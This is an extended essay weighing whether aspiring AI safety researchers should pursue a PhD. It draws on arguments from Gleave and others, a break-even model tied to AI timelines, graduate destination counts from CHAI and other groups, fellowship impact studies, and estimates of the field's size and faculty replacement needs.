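*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, is the fullest defence of the doctorate. The opinions are mainly those of Adam Gleave, who did his at CHAI. He doesn't think most people in AI safety need one, and says that someone who wants to become very good at running experiments should join a strong engineering team. His argument is about "research leads", who come up with research ideas, discard the weak ones and decide what to do when results come in. He thinks they are among the people the field most lacks.

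People learn to judge research ideas by seeing how the ideas turn out, which is slow. Gleave estimates that testing one can easily take six months, so someone working alone might see how ten ideas turn out in five years. An experienced supervisor can often tell at once whether an idea is promising and explain why. A student who brought such a supervisor one idea a week would get roughly 250 judgements in five years, while an Anthropic fellow doing the same would get roughly 17 in four months. Each judgement is only a prediction, but a student who hears enough of them, from several researchers who disagree, learns to make better predictions.

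Gleave thinks the alternatives to a PhD lack either mentorship or the freedom to choose what to research. Independent researchers can pursue any idea but usually have nobody to assess it, and most people need at least an hour of mentoring every two weeks. Company managers usually set the agenda for their engineers. Safety non-profits often have fixed agendas as well, and staff too junior to teach much. A doctoral student usually has several years of funding and can attempt two or more ambitious projects.

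Short fellowships easily meet Gleave's minimum for mentoring, but only for a few months. A commenter on his post guessed that many MATS mentors would gladly keep mentoring afterwards, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. The way Anthropic assigns projects fits Gleave's view that people outside universities get less practice at finding their own projects. But some MATS alumni have founded organisations to pursue their own agendas. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, would not exist without MATS. A short placement can be enough for someone who already has an idea and needs colleagues.

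Gleave also concedes that a doctorate teaches people how to make research succeed but does little to teach them to judge whether the result matters for safety. He recommends that students make up for this at workshops, safety offices and internships. The problem should be smaller at a place like CHAI, where other students also ask whether their results matter for safety, than in a department where only one student cares about safety.

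### Poor supervisors

A commenter on Gleave's post objected that many doctorates teach bad habits. The commenter wrote that some supervisors teach students to use unsound methods and write obscurely, reward fraud, or encourage fights over who owns an idea. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a doctorate under such a supervisor.

Gleave agreed that students should avoid these supervisors, and advised them to read a professor's work closely and put hard questions to current students before accepting an offer. But he rejected the conclusion. Even a mediocre doctorate, in his view, teaches habits that he often finds missing in safety research by people without that training:

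- comparing a new method with a sensible baseline
- repeating an experiment with different random starting points
- reporting how uncertain the result is

Students also learn from classmates, postdocs, courses and peer reviewers. Gleave had seen many people work under flawed supervisors, and most became good researchers.

He conceded that this might reflect whom universities admit rather than what they teach. CHAI's results and the fellowships' results are hard to interpret for the same reason, since Berkeley and the fellowships also select people who were already likely to do well. Nobody has compared similar people who took different routes.

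Other commenters doubted that doctoral students spend much time on the skill Gleave values. One, who had a doctorate in a related field, put it at under 1%, which would be less than 100 hours in a doctorate of 10,000 working hours. This is one person's guess about another subject, and it probably leaves out what students absorb while doing other things. Still, it suggests that not every year of a doctorate should be counted as practice in leading research.

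Finding supervisors is another difficulty. One commenter worried that academics willing to supervise safety students were leaving for industry, as Bowman did. Another offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. Judging by Anthropic's 200 fellows, that prediction looks likely to be right. But few of the fellows have had time to lead a research programme, so it is too early to tell whether they will become the research leads Gleave wants.

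### The case for doing something else

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is by someone who started and quit a doctorate in technical AI safety in Germany, and it warns that its advice may not apply elsewhere. Its main complaint is that most academic papers change nothing. It argues that researchers inside a company hear which problems are urgent and can put solutions into use themselves, while academics have to guess at the problems and then persuade a company to notice their solutions. Academics also advance their careers through publications and citations.

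The author also found doctoral work lonely and poorly managed. Projects run for months before anyone says whether they succeeded, reviewers can reject good papers for bad reasons, and others may publish the same result first. Gleave accepts that doctoral students' mental health is notoriously bad, but thinks much of the strain comes from open-ended research, wherever it is done. If he is right, leaving a university for independent research would not help much, though a structured job might.

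Computing power is a smaller obstacle than many applicants fear. In the comments, the author called it a "medium-sized deal". Academics can study a model's internal workings, build tests, look for weaknesses, or try out a method on a small model. Someone with a bigger budget then has to like the idea enough to repeat it at full scale. The author also thought of experiments but never pursued them for lack of computing power, and that loss is harder to measure.

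The two sides differ most over feedback. Gleave counts a supervisor's weekly comments as fast feedback. The German account measures the time from a project's start to its publication or use, and so finds doctorates slow. In the author's experience, a student might get one meeting a week with someone who isn't an expert in the topic, while company staff see their managers and teammates more often. Both accept that the quality of the mentor matters more than the type of institution. For an applicant who can choose between the two, comparing the prospective supervisor with the prospective manager is therefore more useful than most general advice about universities and companies.

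The author still sees good reasons for some people to do a doctorate. It gives them room to develop their own judgement, and it may be their best available option, since safety jobs are hard to get. It can also add a person to the field, because a safety organisation that loses one applicant will hire another who cares about safety, whereas a university might have given the place to someone with no interest in the subject.

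### Applying now and deciding later

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a late 2024 post addressed mainly to people finishing programmes such as MATS, argues that undecided people can apply without committing. Applications take between a few days and a few weeks, and American departments charge about $80 each, so ten cost about $800. Most deadlines are in December for a start the following autumn, so waiting to be sure delays entry by a year. Applicants have several months to look for a job and can decline the place if they find one.

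Students can also leave a doctorate partway through. Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, observed in the comments on his post *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* that it is easier to drop out of a doctorate than to drop into one. A student can therefore start, watch how quickly AI advances, and move to a company if the work there becomes more urgent. The author who quit in Germany had decided at the outset to reconsider after a while, and later found that this made the decision easier.

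The option is worth less than it was in 2024 because a shortage of places in American departments has made offers less likely. According to the late 2024 post, students who leave can also upset their supervisors and damage the reputation of safety students generally. Professors who have lost safety students to companies may hesitate to admit more.

### A break-even example

A simple model shows what the extra training would have to achieve. Suppose a person could start safety work today and produce one unit of useful research a year for T years, until AI systems can do the work without people. Direct work then yields T units. A doctorate of L years yields a units a year during the training and m units a year afterwards:

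aL + m(T − L)

The two routes are equal when

m = 1 + L(1 − a) / (T − L)

L(1 − a) is the output lost during the doctorate, and T − L is the number of years left to make up for it. With L = 5 and a = 0.5, the student loses 2.5 units of output. If T is 10, five years remain, and the doctorate breaks even if it makes the person 1.5 times as productive. The required multiple rises to 2.25 if T is 7 and to 3.5 if T is 6.

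| Years until AI does the work (T) | Five years, a = 0.5 | Five years, a = 0.8 | Four years, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| 23 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.11 |

The details of the doctorate matter a great deal when time is short, but don't make much difference at T = 23. At T = 6, a student who does useful safety research from the first year (a = 0.8) needs a much smaller gain than one who spends half the time on courses and unrelated projects. A four-year British doctorate has about the same advantage over a five-year one.

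The model assumes that people in direct work never improve, which favours the doctorate, since colleagues and managers teach too. It also favours direct work by assuming that a safety job is available. It ignores pay, health and the chance to leave early. Most importantly, nobody has measured m. One of Gleave's commenters suggested that a threefold gain was plausible because a few researchers produce most of the valuable work. Under the first set of assumptions, a gain that large would justify the doctorate at T = 7 but not at T = 6.

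### How much time is left

Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely on T, the time between starting a program and the arrival of advanced AI. Someone who applies this autumn would start in about September 2027. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would make T about half a year. In July 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032, which would make T about five years. The median expert surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, which would make T about 23 years.

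Under either of the first two dates, a five-year doctorate can't break even, however good the training, because the student would still be enrolled or just finishing. Under the third, a 14% gain is enough to break even. The three dates refer to different things, and a company's target is not a neutral forecast. People might also keep doing useful safety research after machines can do some of it. Still, much of the disagreement about doctorates is evidently about T.

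Lawsen argued in a 2023 post that people should not plan around a median forecast. He used then-current Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 9% chance that the AI system in question already existed and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. If it did not yet exist, the chance that it was more than six years away was 41/91, or 45%. Assuming that a student produces nothing for six years and that work done after the system arrives has no value, he calculated that a doctorate would have to slightly more than double a person's impact to be worthwhile. He thought both assumptions were too pessimistic and saw a doctorate as closer to a junior research job than to more years of school.

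Uncertainty about T can make the doctorate look better in the break-even model too. Suppose T is equally likely to be 3 or 17, averaging 10. Direct work yields 10 units on average. The doctoral student produces 1.5 units in the short case and 2.5 + 12m in the long one, so the two routes are equal at m = 1.33. This is lower than the 1.5 required when T is certain to be 10, because the student loses only a little if AI arrives early and gains a lot if it arrives late.

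A commenter on Lawsen's post still gave a strong reason to hurry. The safety field is growing, so a year of work matters more now, while few people are doing it, than it will later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people working for one year can't replace ten people working for ten. The commenter estimated that a year of field-building work is 10–20% more valuable if it happens one year earlier. If the same rates apply to research, the break-even gain in the ten-year example rises from 1.5 to about 1.8 at 10% and about 2.2 at 20%.

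Lawsen replied that other effects favor a doctorate. Research done just before advanced AI arrives can draw on a better idea of what that AI will be like. Experienced leads may also become more useful as the field fills with junior people who need direction. And a doctorate removes the first, least productive years of a career in direct work, rather than delaying every year equally. These points are reasonable, but they support a doctorate only if the person finishes in time to use the training.

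### Leaving early, and whether employers mind

There are few documented cases of students leaving a doctorate for a safety job. The clearest is the MATS alum who planned to pause a doctorate to work at Anthropic on deliberately misaligned models, which researchers build to study how misalignment arises. Burns very probably left or interrupted his studies for OpenAI. The former student who wrote the German account is happy to have quit but doesn't name a next job. Three cases are too few to show how common leaving is, and university statistics cover only people who graduate.

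Anthropic does not require a doctorate for full-time jobs. Its 2026 advertisements ask for at least a bachelor's degree in a related field, or equivalent experience. Evidence on the other labs is older and second-hand. Commenters on Gleave's post, some of whom had inside knowledge of the companies, said that OpenAI also often hired people without doctorates, and one had joined it without an undergraduate degree. They thought DeepMind had required doctorates for research scientists but not for research engineers, and was becoming less strict.

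A job's minimum requirements don't show who gets hired. Gleave wrote that most research leads at industry labs seemed to have doctorates at the time. The author who quit in Germany points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic had no graduate degree. Both observations can be true, but two prominent exceptions are weak evidence about an ordinary applicant's chances. Someone without a doctorate needs another way to show they can do research, which is the main use of the papers and references from a short fellowship.

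Government agencies may be stricter about credentials than small start-ups are. According to the late 2024 post on applying, this is partly because large organisations can find it hard to judge technical ability for themselves. UK AISI seems to be an exception, since Alexandra Souly joined it with a master's degree and Xander Davies joined before he began his doctorate. Universities almost always require a doctorate for a professorship in computing, so people who skip the degree usually give up the chance to supervise doctoral students.

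## What the destination counts show when compared

The groups and doctoral fellowships with usable records cover 77 people who have finished, or probably finished, a doctorate. The latest post is known for 36 of them.

| Group or fellowship | People | Frontier lab | Other company | Safety non-profit | Government | University | Unknown | Date of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2026, some entries older |
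| Bowman's students, NYU | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2024–2026 |
| Krueger's students, Cambridge | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2022–2024 |
| London training centre | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2025 |
| Gal's group, Oxford | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 2025–2026, one undated |
| Open Philanthropy fellows, 2018–2020 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12 | 2020–2026, nine undated |
| Later fellows known to have finished | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2026 |
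| **Pooled, each person once** | **77** | **13** | **4** | **6** | **0** | **13** | **41** | |

Six people appear in two rows. Milli, Hendrycks, Gleave and Lauffer trained at CHAI and also held fellowships, and Gomez and Lyle were Open Philanthropy fellows in Gal's group. Counting them twice would raise the frontier lab total from 13 to 16.

Nearly 60 people have won Open Philanthropy, Buterin or Cooperative AI fellowships since 2021. Most are probably still studying, so the table includes only the three known to have finished (Gleave, Lauffer and Jin). That row has no unknowns because it only includes people whose jobs are known, and its percentages mean nothing on their own. The table omits OpenAI's grant holders, because even their number is uncertain, and Torr's group at Oxford, because many of its students finished before the group worked on safety.

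Of the 36 people whose posts are known, 36% work at frontier labs, 36% at universities, 17% at safety non-profits and 11% at other companies. Twenty of the 36 came from CHAI at Berkeley, so these percentages mostly describe one group. The posts of the other 41 people are unknown, so the frontier labs' share of all 77 could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the 41 work at one, to 70%, if all of them do.

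### What five out of 15 can prove

Small counts are imprecise even when no one is missing. Five of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's alumni list (33%) work at frontier labs. If every CHAI student had the same chance of ending up at a lab, a chance somewhat above or below 33% could easily produce five of 15, just as a fair coin often gives nine heads in 15 tosses.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of underlying chances that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a version that works for small groups:

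(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of people, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 1/3 and n = 15, this gives

(0.333 + 0.128 ± 0.271) / 1.256 = 0.15 to 0.58

If the true chance were 15%, we would expect just over two of the 15 to be at labs, so five would be unusually many. If it were 58%, we would expect nearly nine, so five would be unusually few. The count is therefore compatible with a group that sends anywhere from one in seven of its graduates to more than half of them to the labs. Narrowing the range to about ten points either side would take about 85 graduates with known jobs.

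None of the 36 people with known posts works in government, but the confidence interval runs from 0 to 10%, so the true rate could be three times the national rate of 2.9%.

The interval covers only chance variation. It is calculated as if people chose their jobs independently, although Gates works at an organisation that Gleave founded. It also leaves out the uncertainty from former students whose jobs are unknown, which is larger here. Chance alone gives a range of 22% to 52% for the labs' pooled share, while the possible answers for the unknown jobs give a range of 17% to 70%. Tracking down a few dozen former students would therefore improve the estimate more than any statistical technique.

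### Companies and universities

Only CHAI has a first post on record for all its known graduates, so only CHAI can fairly be compared with the national surveys, though seven of its 20 first posts are assumed. Seven graduates went first to frontier labs and two to other companies. All nine would count as industry in the surveys, which makes CHAI's industry share 45%, compared with 61.7% for American computing doctorates in 2025. The 95% confidence interval for nine of 20 is 26% to 66%, so CHAI's industry rate could well be the same as the national one. The university shares are closer, at 35% for CHAI and 32.2% nationally.

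CHAI graduates do differ in which companies they join. Seven of their nine company jobs were at frontier labs, compared with two of the 16 company jobs in the rest of Berkeley's 2026 graduate showcase. If we assigned these 25 jobs at random, CHAI graduates would have about a 0.2% chance of getting at least seven of the nine lab jobs. Two people in the showcase did not name their employers, but even if both were going to labs, that chance would be 1.6%.

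CHAI does not seem to send unusually many graduates into industry, but those who go are much more likely to join a frontier lab. The difference would probably be larger if all the CHAI graduates had finished in 2026, because the labs employed far fewer people in the late 2010s. But the difference may reflect thesis subjects more than anything CHAI does.

### Do safety groups send more people to non-profits?

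The only national figure for comparison is the federal survey's 3.1% for all non-profits, which excludes postdocs. Without its four postdocs, CHAI has 16 first posts, four of them at safety non-profits. If the true rate were 3.1%, about one in 800 groups of this size would have four or more first posts at non-profits.

That seemingly conclusive result depends on counting Chan and Filan, who may never have finished their doctorates. The federal survey counts only people who did. Without them, CHAI has two out of 14, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The remaining two, Gleave and Hendrycks, both went to organisations they had helped to found.

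In a second comparison, none of the 21 other Berkeley graduates in the showcase was going to a non-profit, while four of CHAI's 20 were. If four non-profit jobs were assigned at random among these 41 people, all four would go to the CHAI group about 5% of the time.

There is almost no evidence that groups other than CHAI send graduates to safety non-profits. Of the 16 people from other groups whose latest job is known, only Pfau works at one, and he may not have finished his degree. CHAI appears to have sent unusually many people to non-profits, but extending this claim to safety groups in general would require data on the 41 missing jobs, or at least those from London and Oxford.

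### Who appears in the lists

Groups have good reason to publicise the graduates who did well. The Future of Life Institute lists a later job, a professorship, for only one of its Buterin fellows, Jin. Researchers who search for graduates whom the groups don't mention will also find the prominent ones first. Nine of the 13 Open Philanthropy fellows with known posts are in the table only because they are prominent.

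Destination counts can considerably overstate the share of graduates with prominent jobs if those graduates are easier to find. Suppose half of a group's 100 graduates have prominent jobs, and an outsider can find 80% of these people but only 40% of the rest. The outsider finds 40 with prominent jobs and 20 without, and concludes that two-thirds have prominent jobs.

An alumni list can also include people who didn't do a PhD with the group. Counting all 22 people on CHAI's list would raise the number at universities from three to seven. Two of the four extra people are former postdocs who became professors. The other two, a former staff member and a former undergraduate, are doctoral students elsewhere.

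Alumni lists tend to omit recent graduates, as CHAI's omitted Lauffer and Zhu. If labs hire more safety graduates each year, a list that is a year or two out of date will always understate the labs' share. Departures from a large new group affect the totals more than departures from one that has stopped growing, so the London centre, whose first students finished only recently, will probably change the totals most.

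The totals for first and latest jobs understate how many graduates have moved between destination classes. Four of CHAI's 20 graduates have done so, but the total for other companies stayed at two because Fisac left that class for a university and Gilbert left a university to join it.

These distortions push the counts in different directions, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for them. Lists that are updated late undercount people at labs, while looking for famous names overcounts labs and professorships relative to small companies.

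### Year, supervisor, funder and country

The clearest difference in the counts is between CHAI's earlier and later graduates. Two of the 14 who graduated up to 2023 went straight to a frontier lab, compared with all four who have graduated since. If graduation year made no difference, there would be only about a 0.5% chance that all four recent graduates would be among the six who went to labs.

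That figure overstates the evidence, because the pattern was visible before anyone chose where to divide the years. Some of the students CHAI lists as current have probably left too, and if just three of them had gone somewhere other than a lab, the 0.5% would rise to about 6%. Still, the labs plausibly attract graduates more strongly than they used to, because they have expanded enormously since the first CHAI students graduated.

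These counts can't be used to compare supervisors. Bowman has two former students with known posts, Gal has three and Krueger has none. Russell supervised so many of CHAI's students, often jointly, that there is no comparable group without him.

Funders are nearly as hard to compare. Frontier labs employ 38% of the early Open Philanthropy fellows with known posts and 40% of CHAI graduates. The intervals, 18% to 64% and 22% to 61%, are too wide to show that the two groups join frontier labs at similar rates. Milli and Hendrycks also belong to both groups.

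A comparison of Britain with the United States would mostly measure which websites list people's jobs, because 26 of the 30 people from London, Oxford and Cambridge have no known post, compared with three of the 25 from CHAI and NYU. Country could still easily affect where people go, through visas, the length of the doctorate and access to government jobs.

### Selection or training

Most of the graduates with known jobs had won either a place in a very selective department or a fellowship with hundreds of applicants, so their jobs might reflect abilities and ambitions they had before their training rather than the training itself.

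With so few early Open Philanthropy fellows, it is hard to tell whether there is a strong selection effect. Eight have Open Philanthropy biographies that mention earlier time at Google, DeepMind, Facebook or OpenAI. Of the four in that group whose latest posts are known, two are at frontier labs, compared with three of the nine other fellows with known posts. A strong selection effect would probably produce a gap in this direction, but one person joining or leaving a frontier lab would change the first group's 50% share by 25 percentage points.

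A better comparison needs people who were equally promising but did not get the place or the money. For CHAI, these could be students admitted to Berkeley in the same years who wanted a CHAI supervisor but ended up with someone else. They would have similar interests and the same university's name on their degrees. For a fellowship, they would be the finalists who narrowly missed out.

### What happened to the runners-up

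No one appears to have made this comparison for an AI safety fellowship. Researchers have made it for the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship, because the foundation publishes the names of both winners and "honorable mentions", who are applicants it considered worthy but did not fund.

Le and Bartolone (2015), in *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)*, used a 2012 survey of both groups. They also compared fellows who had finished a doctorate with a national sample of people with doctorates. The choice of comparison group made a large difference:

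| Share of people | Fellows with doctorates | National sample | Gap | All fellows | Honorable mentions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in higher education | 59.8% | 49.7% | 10.1 points | 54.8% | 50.7% | 4.1 points |
| Research and development among main activities | 81.4% | 64.9% | 16.5 points | 68.6% | 66.4% | 2.2 points |

The fellowship seems to produce many more researchers when its fellows are compared with the national sample. Most of that advantage disappears when the comparison is with the runners-up, and the remaining 2.2 points are not statistically significant. The two comparisons aren't perfectly parallel, because the second includes people who never finished a doctorate. Even so, comparing CHAI graduates or Open Philanthropy fellows with national base rates carries the same risk of mistaking good selection for good training.

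Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) made the comparison more carefully in *Training across the academy*. They took winners and honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005 and paired people of the same sex who had attended similar colleges and studied the same field at the same graduate school at about the same time. They then matched the groups again on other traits, including whether a student had published before the award. This left 3,678 people in the sciences, engineering and the social sciences.

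Winning raised the chance of completing a doctorate by 2.5 percentage points, of taking a postdoc first by 5.7 points, and of going first to an academic research post by 4.3 points. It had no statistically significant effect on the chance of getting a tenure-track job. Winners also published more and were more likely to write papers with their supervisors. The increase in joint papers is reassuring for funders who worry that paying students directly will isolate them, although one winner told the researchers that their department had not supported their proposal.

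Matching can only balance traits that appear in the data. The panels also read essays and references, and may have preferred the winners for reasons that later helped their careers, which would make the estimated effects too large. An honorable mention is also a distinction and may have helped the runners-up, which would make the estimates too small.

A regression discontinuity design deals with the first problem by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff for funding. The two groups should be nearly identical on average, so a jump in later career outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the grant. The design has mostly been used to study researchers who already have doctorates. Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, used it to study applicants to the US National Institutes of Health. They found that a postdoctoral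 fellowship led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of roughly 20%. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, a Dutch study of grants for postdocs, found that rejected applicants were as likely as winners to stay in academia.

Funding may matter more to students who would otherwise have none. Nisticò's *The Effect of PhD Funding on Post-degree Research Career and Publication Productivity* found that funding had a strong effect on entering a research profession among new graduates of all Italian universities. Some doctoral students in Italy receive no grant, whereas most American runners-up can expect an assistantship. The Open Philanthropy fellows were mostly at rich American departments, so they resemble the American case. Coefficient Giving's newer programme favours people who can't find money elsewhere, so it may be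 closer to the Italian one.

Safety funders care most about whether graduates join a frontier lab or a safety non-profit, and whether they do safety research or some other kind of AI research. None of these studies covers either choice. A fellowship restricted to one subject could also change people's topics more than a general science award does. But the American results are a useful guide to how large an effect to expect on jobs. If Open Philanthropy's fellowship had raised the chance of taking a postdoc by 5.7 percentage points, only about two of its 41 fellows would have taken one because of the award.

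The existing fellowships have too few winners for a study to detect an effect that small. A study would need roughly 2,000 winners and 2,000 runners-up to have an 80% chance of finding a 4.3-point difference. The Open Philanthropy, Buterin and Cooperative AI programmes have supported little more than 80 doctoral students between them. Comparing all of these students with the same number of runners-up would give a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That comparison could still show whether a fellowship had drawn a large share of its winners into safety research, which is what a funder would hope for.

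Funders should already have the necessary names. The Future of Life Institute, for example, offers to reimburse shortlisted applicants' fees for up to five doctoral programmes, so it presumably knows which of them missed out. Publishing their names as honorable mentions, with their consent, would let outside researchers follow both them and the fellows. Most of the recent fellows won't finish their PhDs for several years, but Open Philanthropy's applicants from 2018 to 2020 have been working long enough for a study to begin now.

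## How graduate destinations shape the field

AI safety is still a small field, so the career choices of a few dozen graduates can matter. *Safety Research & Resources*, a page in an online reference work on AI risk, estimates that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and policy. When graduates and professors join frontier labs, fewer people are left in academia to train future students.

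### How many people work on AI safety

These estimates come from a 2025 count of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety. The person who made the count looked at each organisation's website, staff profiles and research, then guessed how many people worked on safety full-time. Sorting the organisations that were still active by type of employer gives these totals:

| Employer | Technical | Governance and policy | Total |
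|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Other companies | 73 | 0 | 73 |
| Non-profits | 239–269 | 331 | 570–600 |
| Government | 51 | 85 | 136 |
| Universities | 131 | 53 | 184 |

The non-profit figure is a range because the count lists one organisation twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The non-profit row is also much broader than the category of safety non-profits used for graduates, since it includes think tanks and campaign groups that work on general AI policy.

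The table's figure of 110 people at frontier labs is probably much too low. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reportedly estimated that 373 people work on safety at four labs, or 3.4% of their staff. That is more than three times the table's figure.

Different definitions of a safety job may explain much of the gap. The 2025 count lists 25 people at OpenAI, while press reports have put its safety staff at around 200. The larger number probably includes people who test products and deal with misuse, as well as those who research how to control future systems. If the labs had 373 safety staff instead of 110, their share of the field would rise from about 10% to 28%.

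The university figure seems to include doctoral students, since a professor's research group could hardly reach ten people without them, but the count does not list them separately. The count is also patchy. It lists 10 people at CHAI, though one of CHAI's researchers replied that 18 would be closer. It lists 15 in David Krueger's Cambridge group, although he had left for Montreal the year before. It omits the London training centre, despite its size, and Yarin Gal's and Philip Torr's groups at Oxford.

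The count also misses academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety group. According to *Safety Research & Resources*, 80,000 Hours estimates that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, counting researchers at labs and universities. So 1,100 is better read as a minimum than a best guess. No one appears to have published a separate total for doctoral students.

The same page gives yearly growth of 21% for technical research and 30% for governance. At those rates, technical research doubles in under four years and governance in under three. The technical rate may be too low. The count uses each organisation's present size for all earlier years, so it includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind as early as 2010. Overstating the early numbers makes later growth look slower than it was.

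### How many graduates must become professors

Whether universities can keep training doctoral students in AI safety depends partly on how many of their graduates become professors.

Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, adapted a measure from epidemiology to this question. The reproduction number of a disease is the average number of people infected by one case. The academic version is the average number of doctoral graduates one professor produces over a career:

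R₀ = (doctorates per year ÷ number of professors) × length of a career in years

"Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings" (2014) estimates that an American engineering professor graduates an average of 7.8 PhDs over a career. If the number of professorships stays the same, only one of those 7.8 graduates, or 12.8%, can take over the professor's post. A field that graduates PhDs at this rate and trains all its own professors therefore needs about 13% of its graduates to become professors to keep the number of professors constant.

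The figure has changed little since. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* (Roy, Velasco and Edwards, 2024) found that professors produced an average of 8.1 PhD graduates each over an assumed 20-year career, based on data for 2006 to 2021. That leaves tenure-track posts, the kind that can lead to a permanent professorship, for 12.4% of graduates. For computer science in 2018–2021, the paper estimated that 87–88% of graduates would not get one.

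Larson and colleagues took their result as a sign that universities produce more doctorates than academia can absorb. Discover, a popular science magazine, objected that many graduates don't want to be professors, so a number well above one doesn't necessarily mean there are too many graduates. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the 13% figure, which depends only on how many professors retire and how many students each one trains.

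Three of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's alumni list (20%) are professors. If each of them trained 7.8 students with the same prospects, each would produce about 1.6 new professors, more than enough to keep the number of professors steady. Adding the five graduates missing from the list gives four professors out of 20, the same share. But of the nine graduates who worked most directly on safety, only Dylan Hadfield-Menell (11%) is a professor. At that rate, each professor would produce about 0.9 new ones.

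All these groups are too small to distinguish from 13%. The 95% confidence interval for three out of 15 runs from 7% to 45%.

A growing field needs a higher share. With 20-year careers, about 5% of professors retire each year, and each professor produces 7.8/20, or 0.39, graduates a year. If the number of professors is to grow at a yearly rate g, the share of graduates who must become professors is

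s = (0.05 + g) / 0.39

| Yearly growth in professors | Share of graduates needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 3% | 21% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 21% | 67% |

If 20% of graduates became professors, as at CHAI, the number of professors could grow by a little under 3% a year, doubling in about 25 years. For that number to keep up with the 21% growth in technical research, two-thirds of graduates would have to become professors. The share needed is actually higher, because today's graduates started their PhDs when there were fewer professors to admit them.

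A young field gets many of its professors from other subjects, as AI safety got Torr from computer vision. Persuading an established professor to change subject adds a supervisor sooner than training a new PhD student does.

A few professors also train far more than eight students. As of September 2026, CHAI listed 11 current students under Russell, five of them shared with someone else. If each shared student counts as half and every student finishes in the national median of 5.7 years, he would produce about 30 doctorates over 20 years. Only one of those 30 graduates would have to become a professor to replace him, though that person would need to run an equally large group.

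### What students lose when professors leave

When professors move to companies, the field needs more people to replace them. The most detailed study of how these moves affect students covers a period before ChatGPT, when companies were hiring mainly for image recognition and similar work.

*Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) identifies 211 AI professors who left universities fully or partly between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups. The paper then counts how many students from 84 North American universities later founded AI companies.

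When departures of tenured professors four to six years before students graduated were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5% fewer of those students founded AI start-ups, and those who did raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect.

This timing suggests that students lost knowledge they would have gained from the professor. A student who graduates two years after a departure had time to learn from the professor, but one who graduates five years after it probably enrolled after the professor left and never met them. This fits Sam Bowman's departure from New York University. His existing students seem to have carried on, but later applicants lost the chance to work with him.

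Gofman and Jin tested other explanations. If the departures had put off the best applicants, the universities should have enrolled fewer doctoral students who won prestigious AI fellowships, but the economists found no evidence of this. A general decline at those universities would also have affected start-ups in other areas of information technology, but they found no such effect.

The 5% figure does not apply directly to safety research, because founding a start-up is very different from doing research. But the effect was stronger for students with master's degrees or doctorates, and when the professor worked on deep learning, then a new subject that few people could teach. AI safety is in a similar position at most universities today, and a department with only one safety professor loses its expertise in the subject when that person leaves.

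Newer data suggest that moves to industry have become more common. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of university AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% in 2010 to 3.4% in 2021, and from about 4.4% to 6.6% among those under 40. Around 70% of the researchers who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

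If professors left at 3.4% a year on top of retirements, the share of graduates needed to replace them would rise from 13% to 22%, slightly above CHAI's 20%. The real effect is probably smaller, because the 3.4% covers everyone with a university job and at least one paper, including postdocs and some doctoral students, who are expected to move on. If only 1% of professors left each year, the required share would be 15%.

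Pay is an obvious reason for graduates to choose industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that, in 2015 dollars, the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while pay for the top 1% in academia rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The data end before the bidding for researchers that followed ChatGPT, so the gap is probably wider now.

Fortune (2025) interviewed engineering professors and department chairs at four American universities and found them divided over whether company offers were causing a brain drain. Jim Collins, a professor at MIT, worries about students who leave before finishing their degrees. In a quotation reproduced in Michael Parekh's newsletter, he compares hiring them to "eating seed corn for the field", because fewer will become professors.

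### Why the labs might be the right place

Bowman and others have encouraged safety researchers to consider jobs at frontier labs. A safety method has to reach the people who train the models, and a colleague can get it to them faster than a professor who relies on someone at the company reading a paper.

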